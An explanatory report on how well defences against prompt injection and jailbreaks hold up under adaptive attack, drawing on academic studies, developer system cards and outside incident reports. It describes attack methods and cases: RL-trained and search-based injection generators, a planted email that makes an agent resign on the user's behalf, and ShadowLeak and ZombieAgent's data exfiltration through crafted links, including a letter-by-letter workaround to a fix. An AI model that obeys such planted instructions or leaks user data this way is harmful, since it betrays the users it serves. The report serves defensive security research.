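Security researchers' convention for such tests goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should need to be secret, because an army can replace a stolen key much more easily than a whole system. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applies the same standard to chatbots, and assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Ciphers also rely on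 limits to computing power, but those limits are far beyond any existing machine, so a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't meet this standard.

A trained model has no secret key to change, although some defences add a secret. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the retrieved content. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, the retrieved content probably prompted them, so MELON flags an attack. An automated attack with no information about the second run got past MELON 76% of the time. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker MELON's design, it wrote instructions that applied to the user's real task but not to a summary, and succeeded 95% of the time.

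### Twelve defences and four families of attack

Nasr and 13 coauthors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. Three add wording to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the retrieved text. Three train the model, four use a separate filter to spot attacks, and two, including MELON, depend on a secret. A couple target jailbreaks, and the rest target prompt injection.

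Every attack proposed some texts, scored how close each came to working, revised the best ones and repeated the process. The four families of attack differ in how they produce new texts. Gradient attacks use the target's weights to calculate which tokens to swap. Reinforcement attacks use the scores to train a language model to write better attacks. Search attacks have a language model rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, without changing that model's weights. In the fourth family, people write the texts.

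These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. They still succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard, the most resistant filter, when it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PIGuard cut that model's benign utility from 74% to 39%. The team chose the attacks it expected to work best on each defence and mostly used the same benchmark as the defence's developers. The percentages therefore show that the defences can be broken, but they can't be used to rank the defences by strength.

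### What happened to the trained defences

Nasr and colleagues attacked StruQ using its developers' own test, in which an attacker tries to make the model print a fixed phrase instead of answering the question. Their attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in every case they tried. StruQ filters out imitations of its reserved tokens, but the attacker could still imitate a system message in ordinary words. The team checked the successful attacks by hand. At one stage the attacker had learned to raise its score by repeating the phrase many times, which shows only that language models tend to echo repeated text.

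Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on the static attacks in AgentDojo. The search attack raised it to 96%. The table shows the team's own measurements on 80 AgentDojo tasks, with up to 800 tries at each. Meta-SecAlign 70B is a further-trained version of Llama-3.3 70B, so comparing the first two rows shows the effect of that training. The last column covers only the tasks on which the attack succeeded.

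| Model | Static attack | Search attack | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training stopped six out of seven attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in the static test, but it mostly just delayed an attacker who kept trying, by about 23 tries. GPT-5 Mini resisted attack on a quarter of the tasks. The team believes an attacker with a larger budget would succeed on most of those too, but didn't test this.

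Other groups found the same pattern with different attacks. He et al. reported that the defences that did best against static attacks, including Meta-SecAlign, failed up to 50% of the time under adaptive attack. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had almost completely stopped static attacks on a GPT-4o mini agent. Its adaptive attacks got past all of them except Progent, which limits what the system around the model can do.

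The three trained defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had all learned from examples prepared during development, not by reinforcement from attacks that kept changing. StruQ was trained on good answers and Meta-SecAlign on pairs of answers. Circuit Breakers, which failed 100% of the time, was designed to stop jailbreaks. The study is therefore strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence against the newer methods.

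### The lesson from image classifiers

Nasr and colleagues had seen this happen before, in programs that label images. About a decade earlier, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to an image's pixels, often too small for a person to notice, could make a classifier label it wrongly. An obvious remedy was to train the classifier to label a prepared set of altered images correctly. It learned to do so, but an attacker could still fool it by calculating new alterations for the trained classifier.

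It worked better to recalculate the attack throughout training. Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the standard version of this method in 2018. For an image *x* with the correct label *y*, it looks for weights θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

The inner part finds the change δ that does the most damage to the current classifier, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that damage. The old δ may then no longer be the worst one, so the next step has to search again. According to Nasr and colleagues, only training of this kind has given image classifiers meaningful protection, and only against the kinds of change included in the search. The limit ε sets the maximum size of a change. A classifier trained on changes of up to 3% in each pixel's brightness may still fail when the changes reach 10%, or when someone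 rotates the picture.

Text has no natural equivalent of ε. *May I have your Attention?* points out that image researchers could limit how much an attacker distorted a picture, whereas someone who plants text in an email or web page can usually add as many words as they like. Chatbot developers have to set limits in other ways, such as by deciding which parts of the input an attacker may change and which program searches for attacks.

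In *GPT-Red*, a large-scale effort at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model together with a varied group of defending models, so that each side had to adapt to the other. The attacker could usually change one tool result or a few unimportant files. In a smaller controlled experiment, defenders trained this way became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against an attacker with frozen weights, even one that could revise its attacks after seeing them fail.

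OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For testing, the company held back the stronger half of a set of attacks, some whole datasets and all programming tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, which is real but far from complete protection against hard attacks absent from its training. GPT-Red wrote both the training and test attacks, so the results don't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker that had learned different methods.

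### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and more than 500 people entered. Entrants wrote text for an agent to retrieve, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the text. Entrants and the search attack both tried 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search attack succeeded on 69% of them.

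The comparison favoured the people, because the search ran once on each combination, while many people could attempt it and only one had to succeed. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The result shows that people can find weaknesses in a defence that survives a good automated attack, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the software.

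Automated attackers have also improved since then. Wallace and colleagues reused scenarios from a separate public competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attackers when it had to write each attack without testing it. GPT-Red, which could practise on the target, succeeded in many more scenarios than the human attackers had.

### Attackers trained to break one target

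The reinforcement attacks on StruQ came from a private model, but RL-Hammer showed that a small open model was enough. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, built RL-Hammer from Llama-3.1-8B and gave it no access to the target's weights. Later, He and colleagues used its attacks as training material.

Wen and colleagues had the attacker target an undefended model and a defended one at the same time, and gave it part of the reward for beating only one of them, so that it would have some successes to learn from. Tricks it discovered on the undefended model sometimes worked on the defended one.

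Ready-made attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time against the commercial models in the study. After training, the attacker RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o, 92% against GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5. The tests used InjecAgent, a benchmark in which an attack succeeds if the agent makes one wrong decision. Longer tasks are harder to hijack because the agent must pick the right tool and fill in details such as an account number.

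Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a poor attacker because, when successes are rare, mode collapse sets in before the attacking model has found a trick that works widely. Besides its bonus for varied wording, PISmith gives extra weight to the rare successes. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the ordinary method succeeded on 5% of single tries and PISmith on 87%. Within ten tries, PISmith succeeded almost every time. It had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 test benchmarks.

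The 5% figure shows how easily an adaptive test can mislead. Someone who had tried only the ordinary method could have truthfully said that Meta-SecAlign withstood an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. PISmith had more trouble with newer models on complex tasks. In AgentDojo, it succeeded against GPT-5-nano 24% of the time with one try and 38% with ten. Training the attacker on more varied tasks raised those figures to 52% and 75%, so the lower figures were partly due to the attacker's narrow training.

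The attack in *May I have your Attention?* needs much more access, namely the model's weights and the full text of the prompt. When a language model computes the next token, its *attention* to each earlier token affects how much that token contributes. The attack searches for extra tokens that draw attention to the planted instruction and away from everything else. GCG, the automated search that often broke StruQ, had almost no success against SecAlign. The attention-based attack succeeded against SecAlign 57% of the time on Llama 3 and 75% on Mistral, using at most 25 extra tokens before the instruction, after it, or both.

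| Attack | What the attacker can use | Defended model | Earlier attacks | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Whether each try worked | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0–21% | 98% |
| PISmith | The model's outputs | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 4–48% | 87% |
| Attention-based | Weights and full prompt | SecAlign (Llama 3) | About 0% | 57% |
| Attention-based | Weights and full prompt | SecAlign (Mistral) | About 0% | 75% |

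The RL-Hammer and PISmith rows come from different benchmarks. RL-Hammer was the strongest earlier attack in PISmith's tests, at 48%, so its 98% on InjecAgent didn't carry over to harder material. But all the new attacks exposed weaknesses that earlier tests had mostly missed, and two of the three did so without access to the model's internals.

### A swarm of agents against newer models

Most of the models in those tests date from 2024 and 2025. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) that static attacks had stopped working on the strongest models, and that reused human attacks had nearly stopped working on some. They built an attacker from 16 copies of a language model, split into eight teams. The copies share notes, see one another's best attempts and start from a list of strategies that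 worked on an older Gemini model. Together they get 320 tries at each of 100 tasks.

In each task, the attacker tries to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's blood pressure while it is booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose such actions because a model may refuse an obviously harmful instruction without having learned to ignore instructions in retrieved content. The figures therefore measure how often a model obeyed instructions in retrieved content, and some of the models that did so might have refused a harmful instruction, such as one to steal a password.

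With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the swarm broke 99 of the 100 tasks against each of three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It broke 90 against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon itself was the most resistant target, but it failed on 13 tasks within 150 tries and on 34 within 320.

The strength of the attacker made a large difference. A swarm of Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash agents broke none of the tasks against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm, its agents gathered around promising ideas sooner and were better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. An unchanged defence may therefore become less effective when attackers get access to a better model.

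### Defences that held for 250 rounds

Deciding when to stop is another problem in adaptive testing. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) attacked several defences for up to 500 rounds each, with ten attacks per round. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The attacker messaged the chatbot directly, as a user would, rather than through retrieved content, and tried to extract three secrets from its hidden instructions.

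The defended model was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. For most of a campaign, the attacker got nothing or a few harmless phrases, and then it extracted the secrets within a single round. This happened in round 39 against a filter on the user's messages, round 49 against added security rules and round 84 against markers around the user's text. An "instruction hierarchy" lasted until round 247, and a prompt with security rules at both ends lasted until round 277, after more than 2,700 attacks. The hierarchy was wording in the prompt that ranked the developer's instructions above the user's, so its failure doesn't show how long a model trained on such a hierarchy would last.

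Each of these breaks comes from a single campaign, so luck may explain some of the order in which the defences broke. Still, after 25 rounds the defence with rules at both ends had leaked only a fragment of the prompt, so a tester who stopped there would have had no warning of the later break.

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but when they combined all the defences except a filter on the chatbot's answers, 5,000 attacks revealed no secrets and caused only 23 minor leaks. They recorded no leaks in any test with the filter. However, the filter blocked any answer containing text from the hidden instructions, and the scoring program looked for leaks in much the same way, so both could have missed a secret that the chatbot spelled out letter by letter.

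### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.4%, the share of tries that succeeded when paid workers attacked OpenAI's trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R. The chance of at least one success would then be about 4% in ten tries, 33% in 100 and 98% in 1,000. An attacker would need 173 tries for an even chance, compared with 46 against the untrained model, where 1.5% of tries succeeded. On these assumptions, the training almost quadruples the number of tries an attacker needs, but it doesn't stop someone who can make that many.

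The workers succeeded less often than the formula predicts. They made an average of 52.4 tries per task against GPT-5-Mini-R, which should give success on about 19% of tasks, but Guo and colleagues observed 11.7%. Rounding can't explain the gap, since any *p* that rounds to 0.4% gives a prediction of at least 17%. The formula came closer for the untrained model (39% predicted, 36.2% observed) and for the trained model with an output monitor (8% predicted, 7.1% observed).

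The formula gives too high an estimate because tries at the same task aren't independent. Some tasks are easier to break, and some workers are better at breaking them. Someone who has failed 40 times may also be rewording the same bad idea. If 0.4% is the share of all tries that worked, there were roughly 56 successes in 13,900 tries, but they fell on only 31 of the 265 tasks. Once a worker found a trick, it often worked again. The number of tries also varied, and an extra 50 tries at a task where someone is stuck are less likely to succeed than the first 50 at a new one.

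Suppose, for example, that 16% of tasks can be broken, with a 2.5% chance of success per try, and the rest can't be broken at all. The average chance per try is still 0.4%. After 52 tries, the attacker would have broken 11.7% of tasks, the same share that Guo and colleagues observed. But after 1,000 tries the figure would be 16%, not 98%. The workers' results can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because few people will try the same task 1,000 times.

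Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure. The swarm broke 13% of tasks against Gemini 4 Argon in its first 150 tries. At a constant rate, it would have broken about 26% by the 320th try, but it broke 34%. With only 100 tasks, chance may account for part of that difference, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the constant rate predicts the final result almost perfectly. The campaigns by Deep and colleagues are a clearer case. Thousands of tries achieved almost nothing before a sudden success, so the early success rate would have been a poor guide to later results.

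### Whether real attackers have this much access

A success rate of 96% in an adaptive test doesn't mean that 96% of planted instructions will work on chatbots in public use. Someone who plants text on a web page usually can't see how a stranger's chatbot responds, let alone revise the text 300 times. A company may also notice repeated attacks and block the account. *May I have your Attention?* describes its assumption that the attacker knows the full prompt as "often unrealistic". Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's protections around its models for their main tests, and Wallace and colleagues say that their test of GPT-5.6 overstates the success of real attackers for a similar reason.

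Attackers can rehearse their attacks. They can sign up for the same chatbot, plant text on a page of their own and revise it until it works, then put the finished version where other people's chatbots will find it. They can also download an open-weight model and practise on it with no company watching. GPT-Red tested messages in a simulation before attacking an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the real machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

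A finished attack can also reach many people. If a planted instruction works on 0.4% of visits, a page with 1,000 visits will produce four victims on average. RL-Hammer often settled on an opening and a closing passage that could surround almost any instruction, so its users could run the training once and reuse the passages.

Rehearsal is more practical when it takes fewer tries. With the settings Wen and colleagues describe, RL-Hammer's full training involved about 99,000 injections, which a company ought to notice. The search attack by Nasr and colleagues needed a median of 58 tries for the tasks it broke on GPT-5 Mini, few enough to pass for ordinary use.

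An attack trained on one model also doesn't always work on another. The version of RL-Hammer trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B succeeded 99% of the time against the larger Meta-SecAlign-70B without any practice on it. But the version trained on GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5, and the one trained on GPT-4o succeeded against it only 1% of the time. An attacker usually has to train on the target or a closely related model, and may have to start again when the developer replaces the target.

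## What developers report about their own products

A developer can attack its own chatbot before anyone else can. The developer has the model's weights, knows every safeguard around the model, and can read reasoning that it hides from users. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all described such attacks, but some report far more numbers than others.

### How OpenAI retrains its Atlas agent

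Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model looks at web pages, clicks and types as the user would. In December 2025, OpenAI explained how it searches for attacks on this agent and then trains the agent to resist them.

The search uses a language model that OpenAI trains by reinforcement learning to write injections. Before finalizing an injection, this attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the draft and runs the simulation again, often several times. The record is much more useful than a pass or fail result because it shows whether the agent nearly obeyed the injection or never considered doing so. OpenAI hopes that access to the agent's reasoning, which outsiders don't have, will help its attacker stay ahead of them.

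When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against it, prioritizing the attacks that the current agent fails to resist. Engineers also use the records to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's prompt and other safeguards outside the model. If OpenAI spots a new trick in a real attack, it can put the trick through the same process. OpenAI had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users by the time it published the post.

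One attack it found starts with an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent finds the email, takes the instructions as genuine, and resigns on the user's behalf without ever writing the reply. OpenAI reports that its attacker can also steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

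The example is good evidence that the search finds serious weaknesses. There is much less evidence about the repair, because OpenAI gave no attack success rate from before or after the retraining. The new agent might resist only attacks very similar to the resignation email, or it might resist a much wider range. OpenAI later published results on held-out attacks for GPT-5.6, which it had trained in a similar way.

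OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams aimed at people. Its stated goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, read its confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions. Staying logged out helps even when the agent is fooled, and OpenAI has since argued more generally for defenses that work this way.

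### Google's tests of Gemini before and after training

Seven months earlier, Google DeepMind had published a much more detailed account, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers wrote thousands of artificial conversations, each containing a secret such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or calendar invitation containing an injected instruction to send the secret to the attacker. The attacker didn't know the secret or the rest of the conversation, so one injection had to work on many users. An attack counted as a success only if Gemini called the right function with the right secret in it.

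Three programs generated the injections. The first was a version of TAP, which Chen, Piet and colleagues had tried on StruQ. The second, Actor-Critic, used one model to propose injections and another to suggest improvements, based on how likely Gemini was to follow them. The third, Beam Search, started with a plain request for the secret, added random tokens to the end, and kept any that made Gemini more likely to comply.

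Shi and colleagues tested each program's best injection on conversations that hadn't been used to develop it. In every setting, at least one program's injection worked against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash in more than 70% of conversations. TAP's success rate was near 100% in almost every setting. Creating a highly successful injection cost less than $10.

The team then tried eight defences that don't require training, such as adding a warning to the prompt or having a second model check the response. They tested each defence against three attacking programs. In 16 of the 24 combinations, injections adapted to the defence did at least as well as injections written for the undefended model.

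In the other eight, adapting the attack made it less effective. This gives a defender little protection, because an attacker can try both kinds of injection and keep the better one. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences made it hard for the programs to measure their progress, without fixing the underlying weakness.

For Gemini 2.5, Google added adversarial training. The researchers generated many thousands of injections based on successful ones from the three programs. They ran the attacked conversations again with a warning in the prompt, then trained Gemini to copy the responses that completed the user's task and ignored the injection. They combined this supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The training included the email function but left out the calendar function, so the calendar results show how well the training carried over to a new tool.

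The table gives the success rates of adaptive attacks that tried to steal a passport number.

| Function | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

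The average fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of 47 percentage points, or about 53%. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%. Much of the drop comes from Beam Search, which nearly stopped working. The average for the other two programs, which write in ordinary language, fell from 91% to 62%. TAP still almost always succeeded against the calendar function, and it found its best injection there in 2,160 queries, half as many as it had needed for Gemini 2.0.

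Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a static test. The team used 1,799 prompts containing injections written for Gemini 2.0 and five tools left out of training. The injections succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had relied on this test alone.

Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than Gemini 2.0, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers think this probably made the improvement smaller, since a model that follows instructions better can also follow an attacker's instructions better. The training doesn't seem to have hurt ordinary performance, as the trained model matched other leading models on a public leaderboard at release.

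The most surprising result is that a warning protected the calendar function from TAP far better than training did. The researchers placed the warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to expose private information. With it, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which had not been trained to resist such attacks. Gemini 2.5 had been trained on responses produced with the same warning, yet TAP succeeded against it 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it.

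The warning suited this test unusually well because the attacker's only goal was to steal private information. It might not stop an injected instruction to delete a file, and it could get in the way of a user who wanted to send a passport number to a travel agent. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it probably fits their simple scenarios too closely. Combining it with training still gave the best result, so they recommend several layers of defence.

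Their tests also used the same three programs that supplied the training attacks, so the results show how the training carried over to new conversations and a new tool, but not how it would carry over to a new kind of attacker. The team thinks that adversarial training protects against known attacks, and that nobody can measure how much it protects against unknown ones.

### Claude after one try and after 200

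Anthropic publishes a long test report, or system card, with its major models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 came out on September 1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a newer Fable model on November 9, but the September card is still useful because it covers several kinds of attack, with and without added safeguards.

Two of its tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. In the coding test, Shade gets 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan trains Shade on these scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones. It has also built a stronger version, trained longer on more varied attacks.

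The added safeguards here are *probes*, which inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The table shows the share of all tries that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did. All three models could reason before answering.

| Model | Attacker | Without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Older Shade | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
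| Opus 5 | Older Shade | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Older Shade | 0.30%, 7 of 40 | 0.09%, 5 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | Stronger Shade | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | Stronger Shade | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | Stronger Shade | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

The probes help much more against an attacker who plants a single email than against one who can rehearse with many tries. In tests of Fable 5.1 against the stronger attacker, they stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. But after 200 tries, the attacker had still broken 36 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

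Opus 5's failure rate without probes rose from under 3% to over 90% when Anthropic tested it against a stronger attacker on the same scenarios. Anthropic describes this attacker as highly permissive, because real attackers can't usually train on the exact task they will face. It still plans to make this attacker its main coding test, which will raise the failure rates it reports.

Sonnet 5 resisted attacks best in most of these comparisons, although it is less capable than Opus 5. Shi and colleagues had similarly noticed that successive versions of Gemini became much more capable without becoming correspondingly harder to attack.

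Claude did much better when it operated a computer through the screen. Shade made 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1, and only two succeeded, in two of the 14 scenarios. Adding the probes didn't change the result.

Anthropic tested browsing in 110 simulated environments that it had kept out of training, with ten tries in each. Fable 5.1 failed in 2.64% of tries, and the failures were spread over ten environments. Anthropic then turned on *auto mode*, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded. The attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7, so they didn't adapt to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. That limitation and the experience with Gemini are reasons for some caution about the perfect score.

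Gray Swan also ran a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that people had written for its public competitions. The attacks covered 37 scenarios, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked on many models. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 tries, the chance was 9.2% against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most others.

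That is a large lead, and Gray Swan's involvement makes it more credible than if Anthropic had run the comparison alone. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had targeted directly, since the attacks would be tailored to them. But the attacks are static, and Claude's coding results show how far a low score can rise when the attacker improves. Anthropic also didn't publish benign utility with any of its injection results, so readers can't tell how much legitimate work the safeguards interrupt.

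### When an older model answers

The figures for Fable 5.1 sometimes include answers from another model. Anthropic places classifiers around Fable 5.1 to stop people from using it for hacking or biological weapons. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead.

In the coding test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests meant for Fable 5.1 and 99% of those meant for the previous version, Fable 5. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 had almost the same attack success rate, 9.26% and 9.70%, but both figures largely reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

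With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and nearly nine in ten of those attacks succeeded. None succeeded on the other 2,826 requests, which Fable 5.1 answered itself.

This does not show that Fable 5.1 is immune. The classifier had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so the rest may have contained weaker attacks. Shade had also practised on earlier Claude models, and if Opus 4.8 was one of them, the attacks would have been better suited to it. The combined figure is the relevant one for users, because an attack does the same damage whichever model it succeeds against, but it is not much use for judging how well Anthropic trained the new model.

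The same problem affects the trend from Fable 5, which came out in June, to Fable 5.1. Anthropic ran the same tests on both models, without the safeguards designed for prompt injection.

| Test | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, one try | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 tries | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Operating a computer, share of tries | 2.50% | 0.07% |
| Browsing, share of tries | 6.04% | 2.64% |
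| Coding, older Shade, share of tries | 9.70% | 9.26% |
| Coding, stronger Shade, share of tries | 86.87% | 56.87% |

Every figure improved, but Anthropic attributes nearly all of the gap in the last row to the use of Opus 4.8. In the browsing test, older models replaced Fable 5.1 in about 16% of attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

Gray Swan's benchmark gives the clearest evidence that the model itself improved. Among the requests that each model answered directly, the attack success rate fell from 1.43% for Fable 5 to 0.07% for Fable 5.1. The computer test also suggests that the model improved, and the older model handled only a tenth of Fable 5.1's requests in that test. Neither result separates the effect of training on injections from the effect of other changes to the model.

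### Comparing one system card with the next

The tests keep changing, which makes it hard to establish a longer trend. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 tries, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

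Those last two percentages are exactly 11 and 8 out of 14. The September test also had 14 scenarios, so it may well have been the same test. Opus 5 failed in only one of the 14 after 200 tries, both with and without probes, so the Opus models appear to have improved greatly within a few months.

The coding results seem to show the reverse. No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 200 tries, whereas even the older version of Shade succeeded in 27 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 in September. Opus 5 could be worse at resisting attacks on coding tasks, but it is more likely that the test got harder. If Gray Swan improved its attacker for coding, it may have done the same for computer use, and the gain on computer use would then be even larger than it looks. The attacks may also have suited the older model better.

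Fable 5's coding figure changed just as sharply. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the June system card, gives it as 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Three months later, Anthropic reported 9.70% for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had failed only 2.09% of the time in June, so the switch to counting its answers can't explain the whole increase. Some other part of the test must have changed too.

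Earlier cards also mislabeled some results. Gray Swan discovered that these results, reported for Claude 5 models answering without reasoning first, came from models that did reason. Anthropic corrected the error in September. Reasoning can make a big difference. Against the stronger Shade, Sonnet 5 failed in 19% of tries with reasoning and 40% without.

New benchmarks can complicate claims of progress. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it reported better resistance to injections than Sonnet 4.6, but based this partly on a benchmark it hadn't used before. A new test is often better than the one it replaces, but to show a trend, the developer also has to run the old model through it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in September.

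A company also decides which result to put first. In its summary of the June card, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. It also found comparable regressions reported in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

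Both descriptions of Mythos 5 can be accurate, since a model may improve on one test and get worse on another. Anthropic published the unfavourable results, which allowed Simula's researchers to point them out. But a customer who read only the summary would have thought better of the model than the full results justify.

Results are even harder to compare between companies, because the attackers, the tasks and the number of tries all differ. Google DeepMind's swarm of agents broke 34 of 100 tasks on Gemini 4 Argon within 320 tries. Gemini looks much safer than Claude if that result is compared with the 38 of 40 coding scenarios that Shade broke on Fable 5.1, but less safe if it is compared with the two of 14 computer scenarios. Outsiders can't resolve this by running one company's attacker on another company's model, because Anthropic doesn't disclose which older Claude models Shade practised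 on, and OpenAI's description of its Atlas attacker isn't detailed enough for anyone else to rebuild it.

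## Attacks and repairs observed by outsiders

Outside researchers can test the products people use, with all the safeguards on. They can't see how the developer trained the model, and they mostly publish the attacks that worked. Their reports are good evidence that an attack is possible, and sometimes that a repair failed, but poor evidence of how often attacks succeed.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

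The best-documented sequence of attack, repair and new attack involves ChatGPT and email. Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that takes up to half an hour to gather material for a report, can read a user's Gmail inbox if the user connects it. In June 2025 the security company Radware reported that one email from a stranger could make Deep Research send out personal data from the user's other emails.

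Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an email that looked like a routine message about a company restructuring but told the agent to find an employee's name and home address, add them to a link, and open it. The attacker controlled the linked site and could see every web address requested from it, so opening the link delivered the data. The user had only asked the agent to research the day's emails. Because the request came from OpenAI's servers, security software on the user's computer or office network couldn't detect it.

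Radware also described the attempts that failed. The agent recognised a plain instruction to send personal data as malicious, and it still refused when the researchers presented it as the user's own request. When they gave it a suspicious link, it searched the web for the link instead of opening it. The researchers then worked out which internal tool opened web pages, partly from the reasoning ChatGPT displayed. They told the agent to use that tool, to keep trying if it failed, and to encode the data first, supposedly for safety. This version worked every time in repeated tests. Much as in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, the defences stopped the obvious attacks but failed once the attackers revised their approach.

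Radware reported the flaw on June 18 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and marked it resolved on September 3. Radware made the flaw public on September 18.

According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, OpenAI's repair stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could open a link only exactly as it had found it and couldn't add anyone's name to it. On September 26, eight days after the announcement, Radware's Zvika Babo reported a way around this rule. The attacker supplies a separate ready-made link for each letter and digit, and the agent opens them in the order that spells out the stolen data, which the rule allows because no link is changed.

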